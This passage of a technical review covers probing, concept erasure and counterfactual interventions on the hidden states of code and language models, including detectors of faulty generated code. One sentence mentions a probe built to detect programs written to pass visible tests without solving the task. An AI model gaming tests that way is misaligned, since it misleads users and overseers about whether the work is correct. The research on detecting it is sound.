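| StarCoder2 | 0.302 / 0.239 | 0.216 / 0.034 | 0.207 / 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.287 / 0.257 | 0.177 / 0.031 | 0.193 / 0.254 |

PtTrust performs better in eight of the nine cases, although its training labels covered only Python. It also outperforms a classifier trained on the raw hidden states in all nine, so the autoencoder seems to help when labels are scarce. That classifier did worse than plain uncertainty on editing and repair, so Huang and Nishikino warn against relying on learned detectors when the code differs from the training data.

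However, line length may explain part of PtTrust's lead. Huang and Nishikino trained the ranking network to put longer faulty lines first, and the measure counts faulty tokens, so a long faulty line adds more to the score than a short one. The comparison omits the obvious baseline of ranking lines by length alone, even though GLANCE did well with little more than that.

Uncertainty does surprisingly well here, given that methods based only on token probabilities did no better on average than random scores in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests. The two results may be compatible because Andriushchenko and colleagues pool the lines of all programs, so a method loses points if it gives every line of an unusual but correct program a high score, whereas PtTrust's test compares lines only within one program. Huang and Nishikino also found that uncertainty was poor at judging whole programs. PtTrust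 was inconsistent at judging whole programs, with an accuracy between 0.355 and 0.845.

### AutoProbe: learning where to look

In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) predict whether a whole program is correct, without trying to locate the fault. Their system, AutoProbe, reads the internal representations of six code generators with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters: two versions each of DeepSeek Coder and Code Llama, and one each of Magicoder and CodeGemma.

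Vu and colleagues first found that the best place to read differs between models. For DeepSeek Coder it was the last token of the whole answer, and for Code Llama the last token of the code. AutoProbe therefore takes hidden states at the first and last token of both the answer and the code, from regularly spaced layers, and learns a weight for each:

αᵢ = exp(w·hᵢ + b) / Σⱼ exp(w·hⱼ + b)

A classifier then predicts from the weighted hidden states. A large weight shows only that a hidden state is useful to the classifier.

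On standalone functions, AutoProbe's accuracy at predicting whether the code would pass its tests was 0.63 to 0.71, depending on the generator. OpenAI's o4-mini, which read the code without access to hidden states, reached 0.91 to 0.97. On code from larger projects, where o4-mini couldn't see the other files, AutoProbe averaged 0.82 and o4-mini did somewhat worse. But about 82% of the project programs were incorrect, so always answering "incorrect" would be about as accurate as AutoProbe. AutoProbe does better than this rule on F1 averaged over both classes (about 0.78 compared with 0.73), so it can partly distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, but less well than its accuracy suggests.

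Vu and colleagues also trained AutoProbe on seven of eight programming languages and tested it on the eighth. The average F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a classifier that read the finished code. But the problems were the same in every language, so AutoProbe could have learned which problems DeepSeek Coder tends to get wrong.

### Checking whether a probe only measures length

A *confound* is a property that helps to predict the right answer but is not what the researchers want to measure. Problem difficulty is one, and prompt length is another, because tasks with long descriptions tend to be harder. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) shows how to test whether length is a confound.

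Di Cicco gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. A linear probe used this hidden state to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe's accuracy is reported as AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5.

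The control removes whatever a straight line can predict from length. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted

h_d ≈ α_d + β_d n

on the training tasks, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and replaced h_d with the difference between the two sides. If one of the numbers rises by 0.01 per token, for example, a 500-token prompt loses 5 from it, plus the constant. A new probe then trains on what is left.

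| Input to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with the linear effect of length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The probe therefore uses much more than length. More flexible predictors given only the length scored no higher than 0.657, so the baseline's simplicity doesn't explain its weakness. However, the control doesn't remove any nonlinear trace of length from the hidden states, and the experiment covers only one model.

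Difficulty remains a likely explanation. The probe makes its prediction before the model has written any line that could be faulty, so it must rely on the task and perhaps on the model's plan for solving it. Outside programming, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a stronger baseline to predict whether a model would answer logic questions correctly. The baseline combined token probabilities with facts about the question, such as its length and the depth of the proof. Its AUC was 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 for hidden states alone, and adding hidden states to the baseline raised its AUC by about 0.05.

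This matters for localization whenever a test pools lines from many programs, as Andriushchenko and colleagues' test does. A detector could do well on such a test by giving every line of a hard task a high score, without distinguishing the wrong line from the others. Ranking lines within each faulty program avoids the problem.

### When prediction is enough

A programmer who reviews generated code mainly needs to know where to look first. A ranking that reliably shortens the search on new code is useful even if the generator didn't use the information behind it, because proof that it did wouldn't make the ranking more accurate.

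Requiring such proof could even exclude the best signals. If a hidden state contains evidence of a mistake that the generator fails to use, the mistake ends up in the code, but a detector can still catch it. For example, language models can miscount letters while encoding the right count. I think this argument holds for a tool that only ranks lines, to the extent that the tests resemble actual use and include simple alternatives, such as line length or scores from another language model.

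The argument depends on the new code being similar to the old. AutoProbe's F1 on Code Llama fell from 0.77 to 0.52 when Vu and colleagues trained it on two other generators, even though all three have the same number of layers and equally long hidden states. The drops for Magicoder and DeepSeek Coder were about 0.10 and 0.07. Changing the task can be just as harmful. On Java repairs, the detector by Andriushchenko and colleagues scored 0.614 after training on other repairs but 0.309 after training on Python functions, where a random detector scored 0.255. The same detector also sometimes flagged correct code that was merely clumsy. Unless we know what a detector relies on, we can't predict which changes will break it, so we have to test it in each new setting.

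Predictive accuracy also does not justify treating the ranking as an explanation. A high score means that a line's hidden states resemble those of lines labeled as faulty in training. Attributing the error to a failure to track a loop would require evidence about how the model produced the line.

The same is true of repairing the model. Changing a hidden state until the detector's score drops may leave the generated code as wrong as before. Similarly, disabling features that mattered only to a truth probe rarely changed Gemma-2's answers. Training the generator to get low scores could teach it to make mistakes that the detector misses. A repair has to target something that affects the output, and identifying it requires an intervention.

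### What this means for syntax

None of these detectors takes a syntax tree as input, yet those that rank lines do so better than chance, so localization doesn't require a tree. It is unknown whether adding one would improve the results, because the studies use different programs, labels and measures, and their scores can't be compared with CoHalLo's.

Syntax could help reduce some of the transformer detector's errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it often raised false alarms on statements that span several lines, and on `if` lines, which `diff` had often mislabeled in the training data. Grouping the lines of each statement would address the false alarms on multi-line statements, but an ordinary parser can do that without hidden states.

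The detectors may still depend on syntax, because the hidden states they read probably contain much of it. AutoProbe's predictions of whether code will run come closest to testing this, but they are hard to interpret. About 96% of the standalone functions by DeepSeek Coder 6.7B ran, so AutoProbe's accuracy of 0.96 is no better than always predicting success. On project code, AutoProbe beat always predicting the more common outcome (0.64 compared with 0.53), but that code can also fail for reasons other than syntax, such as a missing module.

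A more direct test would be to save the generator's hidden states, erase the syntactic subspace from the saved copies and give them to the detector. If this worsened the detector's rankings much more than erasing a random subspace of the same size did, the detector would be using syntax. The test could not show whether the generator uses syntax, because the generator would already have written its code.

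## Erasing a property from hidden states to test whether it is used

To test whether a model uses syntax, researchers erase it from the hidden states during a run and let the remaining layers process the edited states. If the model relies on syntax, its output should get worse in a way that fits the missing information. Erasing syntax from saved copies of the hidden states tests only the detector that reads them.

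Elazar and colleagues named this approach *amnesic probing* and used it to study how BERT predicts words. The hard part is deleting the property, because it is easy to remove too little or far too much.

### Deleting one direction after another

Subtracting a single probe's direction is usually not enough, because a new probe can often find the same property in other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore used *iterative nullspace projection*, a method originally designed to remove bias from models:

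1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states onto the probe's *nullspace*, the set of directions that it ignores.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited hidden states and measure its accuracy.

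A probe has one weight vector for each label, so each round can remove one direction per label. For the 41 dependency labels, such as "subject" and "object", 18 rounds removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

Removing almost any set of that many directions would damage the predictions, so the experiment has two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second restores the erased labels by attaching a vector for the correct label to each hidden state and retraining the output layer. If accuracy does not recover, the erasure must have removed something besides the labels.

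### What BERT lost

In the main experiment, BERT sees the whole sentence and has to reproduce each word from its last hidden state. Without any erasure, it is right 94% of the time. All the numbers below except the directions are percentages:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
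| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

There is good evidence that the model uses parts of speech. Erasing the 12 coarse part-of-speech labels lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions, and restoring the labels reversed the loss. The evidence for dependency labels is weak, because removing random directions lowered performance almost as much and restoring the labels did not fully reverse the loss.

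The errors are also what one would expect if BERT had lost information about which kind of word belongs in each position. In a second version of the experiment, BERT predicted hidden words from their context. Erasing the coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a".

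Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but the output layer does not use. A probe finds them with about 84% accuracy, yet erasing them does not hurt the model's predictions. Only the output layer runs after the erasure, so earlier layers may already have used the boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

They conclude that a probe's accuracy does not indicate how much a property matters. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy is about −0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. (The paper prints the correlation as 8.5, apparently a percentage without its sign.) Six properties are too few to detect any but a very strong correlation. The losses also follow the number of removed directions exactly, so they partly measure how much was removed. If we subtract the loss from removing random directions, the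 correlation rises to 0.58, which is also not significant. The phrase boundary result therefore supports the conclusion better than the correlation does.

### Erasing a property in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to avoid the repeated rounds. They proved that a linear probe can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess exactly when the mean hidden state is the same for every label. This holds for all convex losses, including the one that most probes minimize in training. To erase a property linearly, it is therefore enough to make the means equal. Their formula does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states:

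h̃ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all hidden states. The matrix W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With k labels, there are at most k − 1 independent differences between the mean hidden states of the labels, so LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. For 18 parts of speech, it removed 17. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a probe still scored above chance afterwards.

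The guarantee does not cover nonlinear computation. Suppose that after erasure, one number in the hidden state is always 0 outside a function. Inside a function, it is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from it. But its square is 0 outside a function and at least 1 inside, so a later MLP step could recover the property perfectly.

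A linear score can still be informative in this example. If we rank tokens from the lowest value to the highest, a token inside a function comes before one outside in two thirds of all such pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee concerns average loss, while AUC measures ranking.

Nonlinear traces also matter in practice. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than without the erasure. As long as the hidden states still identify a word as "the", the model can recompute that the word is a determiner.

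Belrose and colleagues respond by erasing the property again at every layer, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit the formula one layer at a time, using hidden states that have already passed through the earlier erasures. This removes any linear trace of the property that a layer has restored. A layer can still use a nonlinear trace, and they suspect that no general method can prevent this without destroying other information.

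Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Removing only part-of-speech information should still leave a model able to predict common tokens more often than rare ones, so part of the damage to Pythia probably comes from disrupting its computation in other ways.

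### Repeating the BERT experiment with smaller cuts

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original tests with both kinds of erasure. The table gives word accuracy in percent, compared with 94.12 for the unedited model:

| Property | Iterative projection | Equally many random directions | LEACE | Equally many random directions |
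|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three tests. But the random control removed far too much for this comparison to show whether BERT uses dependency labels or the finer parts of speech. For dependency labels, it removed 779 directions from a 768-dimensional space, which leaves nothing, so the remaining 4.67% accuracy presumably comes from predicting the same word every time.

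The targeted erasure removed fewer dimensions than its count of directions suggests. In the version with masked words, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 900 directions for the finer parts of speech, but removing them lowered the number of independent dimensions by only 440 out of 760. Many of these directions evidently overlapped, whereas random ones hardly ever do.

LEACE gives more believable results. Erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by about 7 points instead of 85, and erasing random directions barely changes it. Restoring the labels brings accuracy to 96.6%, so the erasure seems to have removed little else. BERT does appear to use information tied to dependency labels, but much less than the original experiment suggested.

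The size of the effect still depends on the method. *Mean projection*, which removes the differences between the label means without rescaling first, lowered accuracy to 79.49% for dependency labels. Belrose and colleagues proved that mean projection can meet the same condition as LEACE, so most of the 7-point difference between the two methods probably comes from damage to other information.

If anything, the random control now changes the hidden states too little. In the version with hidden words, hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals after 41 random directions were removed, but only 0.89 after LEACE erased the dependency labels. (A similarity of 1 means the vector still points the same way.) A fairer control would remove random directions that change the hidden states as much as LEACE does.

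### A task that requires the property

Word prediction is a weak test of whether a model uses a grammatical property, because a model can guess many words without using their grammatical role. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) therefore tested BERT on a task that requires the property they erased, grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do so reliably, BERT has to use the number of the singular subject "boy" rather than that of the plural "keys", which is closer to the verb.

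They erased grammatical number by iterative projection, either at the noun or at the position of the hidden verb. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost:

| Layer | Erased at the noun | Erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions at these layers lowered performance by at most 1 point, so BERT does use the number information that the probes found. The table shows that this information reaches the verb's position by about layer 8, after which the noun no longer matters.

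The zeros in the table have different explanations. At layer 10, a probe can still read the noun's number almost perfectly, but erasing it has no effect because the verb's position already has the information. At layer 7, the number is also readable at the verb's position, and erasing it there has no effect, presumably because later layers can copy it again from the other words. Someone who erased number only at the verb's position in layer 7 would wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use it there.

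Lasri and colleagues also swapped the projections, erasing at the noun the directions learned from verbs, and at the verb those learned from nouns. Neither swap hurt BERT's performance. BERT therefore stores number differently for nouns and verbs, and the projections can't be doing much general damage.

A probe trained on both kinds of word also predicted the grammatical number of hidden verbs almost perfectly, but erasing the directions it found had little effect at the hidden verb. Even a probe with near-perfect accuracy can therefore find directions that the model barely uses at a given position.

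### Complete and selective erasure

An ideal erasure would remove everything about the property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues call these goals *completeness* and *selectivity*. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, to compare a probe's accuracy on two tasks. Tiwari and colleagues note that Canby and colleagues (2025) emphasize the need for both goals in *How Reliable Are Causal Probing Interventions?* An incomplete erasure can make a property look unused when the model relies on what is left, such as a second copy, while an unselective erasure can make an unused property look important.

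Removing a property completely can conflict with preserving the rest of the hidden state. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased the finer parts of speech by iterative projection, a new probe scored 10.8%, below the 13.2% for guessing the most common label. After LEACE, it scored 16.3%, so a little information may have survived in the test sentences. But iterative projection changed the hidden states more. Their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.37, compared with at least 0.89 after LEACE.

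Correlated properties are a harder problem, because even a minimal erasure removes them together. A word with the dependency label that links "the" to its noun is nearly always a determiner, so erasing dependency labels also removes much of the information about parts of speech. Restoring the labels doesn't show which of the two mattered, because it also restores the correlated part-of-speech information.

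One remedy is to test on examples in which the two properties vary independently. Another is to erase with SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes. SPLINCE meets the same condition as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the hidden states and a second label that the researcher chooses. One could then erase dependency labels with part of speech as the second label.

### Edits that open a dormant pathway

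An edit can also change the output through a direction that plays no part in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

h̃ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 inside a function and −1 outside, but the model doesn't use it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the model's output. Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 from a token inside a function, (1, 0), into one outside, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second number changed, but it looks as if the model uses the first.

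The direction v combines a *disconnected* part, which carries the property but has no effect, with a *dormant* part, which has an effect but normally never varies. Erasure has the same weakness, because projecting v out of (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the second number. A probe with weights along v would read the property perfectly, and its training would not discourage putting weight on a number that never varies. LEACE avoids the problem in this example because it removes only directions that correlate with the label.

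Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They consider MLP layers especially prone to such directions because the final matrix of an MLP layer ignores a large set of directions. They also found a direction in the main hidden states that did seem to carry the name order, and supported this with separate evidence about which components of the model read it.

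*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these cases illusions. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that later weights ignore and checking whether patching along the rest still works. The reply applies this test to a tiny network that copies its input x, with hidden state (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The third number carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 gives the correct output, 5. If the ignored part of the third number's direction is removed first, the output is only 1.8, so a good explanation fails the test.

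This counterexample depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that the original code does rescale it, and they expect this to make the discrepancy worse. However, patching along the rescaled part gives the full output of 5. Patching along the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory in this network gives the same output, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

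The reply's criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Patching the MLP direction produced the expected name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Wu and colleagues conclude that the experiment failed to find any relevant structure. They hold that a direction that did work would be a real feature of the network, even if part of it was normally inactive.

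The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. A dormant pathway is as good as any other for controlling a model, but it is misleading as evidence of what the model uses in ordinary runs. It helps to check whether the edited hidden states resemble ones that occur naturally. In the two-number example they do not, because the second number is never 1 in an ordinary run.

### Which part of a direction has the effect

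A probe's direction can pass an erasure test even if the model uses only some of what it contains. One example is the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues tested on Gemma-2. Projecting out its whole direction changed the model's True/False answer for 18.1% of statements. Each of the 16,384 features in their sparse autoencoder has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the input, so the probe's score is approximately

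w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

The natural guess is that the features most aligned with the probe, those with the largest |w·dᵢ|, carry its effect. The table shows how often disabling 16 features changed the answer:

| Features disabled | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting strength | 17.6% |
| Aligned with the probe and important to the model's output | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
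| Most important to the model's output, by gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The guess fails because alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 adds nothing to the score if it is inactive, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 10 adds 2. Disabling the most aligned features removed 13.9% of the hidden state's length, compared with 5.7% for the features that also mattered to the output, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference.

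The effects of disabling different features can also cancel out. As the researchers disabled more of the features that affected both the probe and the model's output, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. Erasing a large subspace could therefore have little effect even if the model uses several directions inside it.

Before applying the method to code, researchers need to check how much of the probe's signal the sparse autoencoder preserves. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe that detects programs written to pass the visible tests without solving the task. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal, so disabling the autoencoder's features showed almost nothing about the original probe.

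### A proposed test for AST-Probe's subspace

Amnesic probing could test whether a hallucination detector uses the syntax that AST-Probe recovers. The design below is a proposal, with no results yet.

Take a detector such as GraphCodeBERT after fine-tuning and train AST-Probe on one of its layers, using programs that are not in the detection test. The probe's matrix B has 128 rows and 768 columns. Its training only encourages the rows to be perpendicular and have length 1, so first adjust them until BBᵀ = I exactly. Then replace the hidden state of every token by

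h̃ = h − BᵀBh

and run the remaining layers. The probe can no longer read anything, because

Bh̃ = Bh − (BBᵀ)Bh = Bh − Bh = 0

All distances between tokens are now 0, so the predicted tree has no structure. Subtracting BᵀB(h − μ) instead leaves every token with the average value in the subspace. The distances are still 0, but the hidden states stay closer to what later layers normally receive.

A control repeats the test with 100 random 128-dimensional subspaces. If AST-Probe's subspace were no different from a random one, it would have about a 1% chance of doing more damage than all 100. Erasing a random subspace removes on average 128/768, or one sixth, of a hidden state's squared length. Erasing AST-Probe's subspace may remove much more, so a second control should use random subspaces that remove as much as it does.

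The effect of erasure also depends on the layer, because classifiers of this kind often read their answer from a special token at the start of the input. Once this token has received the information the classifier uses, erasing syntax from the code tokens has no effect, just as erasing number at the noun had none after layer 8. The test should therefore cover every layer and count separately the faulty programs the detector now misses and the correct ones it now flags.

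| Outcome | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AST-Probe's subspace does much more damage than matched random ones | The detector uses something in this subspace | Whether that is the tree, or something correlated with it such as punctuation or program length |
| Both do similar, moderate damage | No sign that the subspace has a special role | Whether a few directions inside it matter |
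| Both reduce the detector to guessing | The cut is too large | Everything else; repeat with fewer rows in B |
| Neither does much damage | The detector can manage without this subspace at this layer | Whether it uses a second copy, a nonlinear trace or information it collected earlier |

Training a new AST-Probe after the erasure would help interpret the last outcome. If it recovers the tree from the remaining 640 dimensions, the erasure was incomplete. A more flexible probe could detect nonlinear traces, but it might also learn to parse the code by itself.

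The first outcome would also need a follow-up test. RoBERTa's good scores suggest that AST-Probe's subspace contains general features of text, such as which brackets match. One could erase only the information about punctuation and see how much of the damage that causes. Even if the tree itself matters, the detector might use it to recognize a difficult problem or the style of a weak generator instead of a fault. Erasing the tree also can't show how the detector would respond to a different tree.

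## Changing the parse inside a language model

Researchers create *counterfactual hidden states* by editing a model's hidden states until a probe decodes a different parse tree for the same words. If the model uses the parse, its output should change to fit the new tree.

An edited state also has a clearer meaning than an erased one. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, point out that English has no nouns without grammatical number, so no real sentence shows what a hidden state should look like after number is erased. An edit that changes "boy" to "boys" does correspond to a real sentence.

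### One sentence with two trees

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences that stay ambiguous until BERT fills in a missing word:

"The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling."

With "was", the sentence joins two clauses: the woman saw the boy, and the dog was falling. With "were", the boy and the dog are a joint subject, and the woman saw that both were falling. In a standard dependency analysis, the two trees put some of the same words at different distances:

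| Pair | Tree for "was" | Tree for "were" |
|---|---|---|
| saw–boy | 1 | 2 |
| boy–dog | 3 | 1 |
| dog–falling | 1 | 2 |

The experiment has four steps:

1. Run BERT up to some layer and save the hidden states.
2. Pick one of the two trees as the target and measure how far the probe's predictions are from it.
3. Change the hidden states slightly in the direction that reduces this error fastest, and repeat until the error stops falling. BERT and the probe stay the same.
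4. Run the remaining layers on the edited states and compare the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

Suppose a structural probe, which estimates tree distance as a squared distance, places "boy" and "dog" 2 units apart on a single axis. Its estimate is then 2² = 4, and the target for "were" is 1. If x is the gap between the words, the error |x² − 1| has slope 2x. A step of size 0.1 therefore reduces the gap from 2 to 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. Two more steps reduce it to 1.28 and then 1.02, so the estimated distance falls to about 1.05.

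With a linear probe, these steps change only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. This keeps the edit narrow, but a second copy of the tree elsewhere in the hidden state would not change.

Tucker and colleagues edited the hidden states for every sentence twice, once towards each tree. This is a useful control because there is no obvious reason why general damage to the hidden states would make "were" more likely after one edit and "was" more likely after the other.

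### What the edits did to BERT

For each layer of a large version of BERT, the researchers trained a linear depth probe, a linear distance probe, a two-layer distance probe and a three-layer distance probe. They tested the probes on 243 sentences like the one about the boy and the dog.

Edits made with the distance probes shifted the predictions as syntax requires. With the three-layer probe, plural verbs were significantly more likely after an edit towards the plural tree than after one towards the singular tree, at every layer from 4 to 21. The same probe was tested on sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the vet is the one who ran if the blank is filled by an adverb such as "immediately", but is the one the dog scratched if it is filled by "she". Edits towards the tree in which the vet ran made adverbs more likely.

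Edits through the depth probe had no consistent effect, even though "boy" and "dog" are both one level deeper in the tree for "were" than in the other tree. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT uses a representation of syntax based on distance.

The three-layer probe worked better than the linear one. This matters to the dispute over how simple probes should be, because an intervention can justify a complex probe in a way that accuracy can't. A complex probe may be accurate only because it has learned to parse on its own. But if it relied on nothing that the model uses, interventions based on it would be unlikely to push the model's predictions in the right direction.

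The researchers then tested a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions by selecting words from a text. In one example, "smart women and rich men who were desperate" bribed a judge, and the model had to identify who was desperate. The answer includes the women only if "who were desperate" describes both groups. The probes recovered syntax well from this model too, and they recovered the intended trees from the edited hidden states. But the model's answers did not consistently change to match the trees. The choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of tree did, and no probe did better.

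Tucker and colleagues thought this suggested that the question-answering model had not learned to use the syntax it encoded, but said they couldn't prove it. A year later, a different kind of probe gave the opposite result.

### A second copy of the tree

In the second study, from 2022, Tucker and colleagues first checked whether BERT stores syntax more than once. They split each 768-number hidden state at the fourth layer into two halves and estimated how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the tree. The unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits:

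| BERT model | First half | Second half | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the two halves of the word-prediction model held separate information, the whole would carry about 4.8 nats. It carries only 2.7, so at least 2.1 nats must be in both halves. These estimates seem too high, because 2.7 nats is the uncertainty of 15 equally likely depths, and most words in a newspaper sentence are far fewer than 15 levels from the root. The table is therefore better evidence that the halves share information than of how much they share.

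When a model holds two copies of the same information, editing one copy can leave the output unchanged even though the model uses that information. In the earlier example, the copies were (1, 1) and the model's score for `return` was 2h₂. An edit through a probe that reads only h₁ changes the copies to (−1, 1), so the score stays at 2.

*Dropout probes* are meant to prevent this. During training, a random part of each hidden state is set to zero before the probe reads it. If each copy is zeroed independently half the time, a probe that relies on one copy gets no information in half of the examples, while a probe that reads both gets none in only a quarter, so training favors reading both. An edit through such a probe gives (−1, −1), and the score falls to −2.

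With dropout, even the depth probes clearly changed the word-prediction model's predictions. Dropout also increased the effect on the question-answering model. On questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits at layer 2 through ordinary distance probes made the probabilities differ by at most 2% between the two parses. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the difference was roughly 20%. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like "The girl saw the boy with the telescope".

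The second study also used a smaller BERT and trained its probes for longer, which by itself produced a small effect with distance probes. But ordinary and dropout probes gave different results on the same model, so dropout explains much of the reversal. Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting trees but better for finding out what the model uses.

Dropout did not change the result for two models fine-tuned for inference, which judge whether one sentence follows from another. Tucker and colleagues gave them pairs such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green". Both models always answered that the second sentence followed, and no edit moved their probabilities by more than 1%. It is more plausible here than it was for question answering that the models don't use the parse, because the dropout probes had already found effects elsewhere.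 But if the models were almost certain of their answers, an edit could have changed their internal scores without visibly changing the probabilities.

### Supplying the correct tree

If a model uses syntax but sometimes parses a sentence incorrectly, supplying the right tree should help. Tucker and colleagues tried this on 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The singular "was" means the cabinet is green. When they edited the question-answering model's hidden states at layer 4 towards the correct tree, its answers improved.

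Probes with more dropout usually gave larger gains. On the small set of questions used to choose the layer, the best F1 at layer 4 was 75.8 with dropout and 73.4 without it. The probes with the most dropout did worse when the researchers pushed the edits furthest, perhaps because the edited hidden states no longer resembled natural ones.

The trees came from the templates that generated the sentences, so the researchers had already done the difficult parsing for the model. The gain shows that the later layers can use a better tree to produce a better answer. The same test could hardly have shown a gain for the inference model trained on examples designed to defeat shortcuts, because that model was already right 99% of the time.

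### Partial trees in GPT-2

Models that generate text from left to right have to work with unfinished syntax trees. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to two sizes of GPT-2.

They based their probes on a parser that reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a *stack*, a list of the partial trees built so far. At each step, the parser either links the top two trees or reads the next word. After "Even though the band left the party", it can link "party" to "left", which means the band left the party. It can also read on without the link, which is correct if the sentence continues with "went on", because then the band left and the party continued.

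The three probes predict these steps in different ways:

- The *geometric* probe uses the distances and depths of a structural probe. The farther apart the top two words are, the more likely it is to read on.
- The *MLP* probe gives the hidden states of the top two words to a small neural network.
- The *no-stack* probe looks back over all the earlier words and parsing steps.

Eisape and colleagues edited GPT-2's hidden states towards one partial tree or the other and measured the probabilities of different continuations. They used dropout probes for the edits. Only the MLP probe had the expected effect, in both sizes of GPT-2 and at several layers. At layer 2 of the smaller model, edits towards the tree without the link made continuations like "went on" about eight times as likely on average. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but an eightfold increase is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be about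 twentyfold.)

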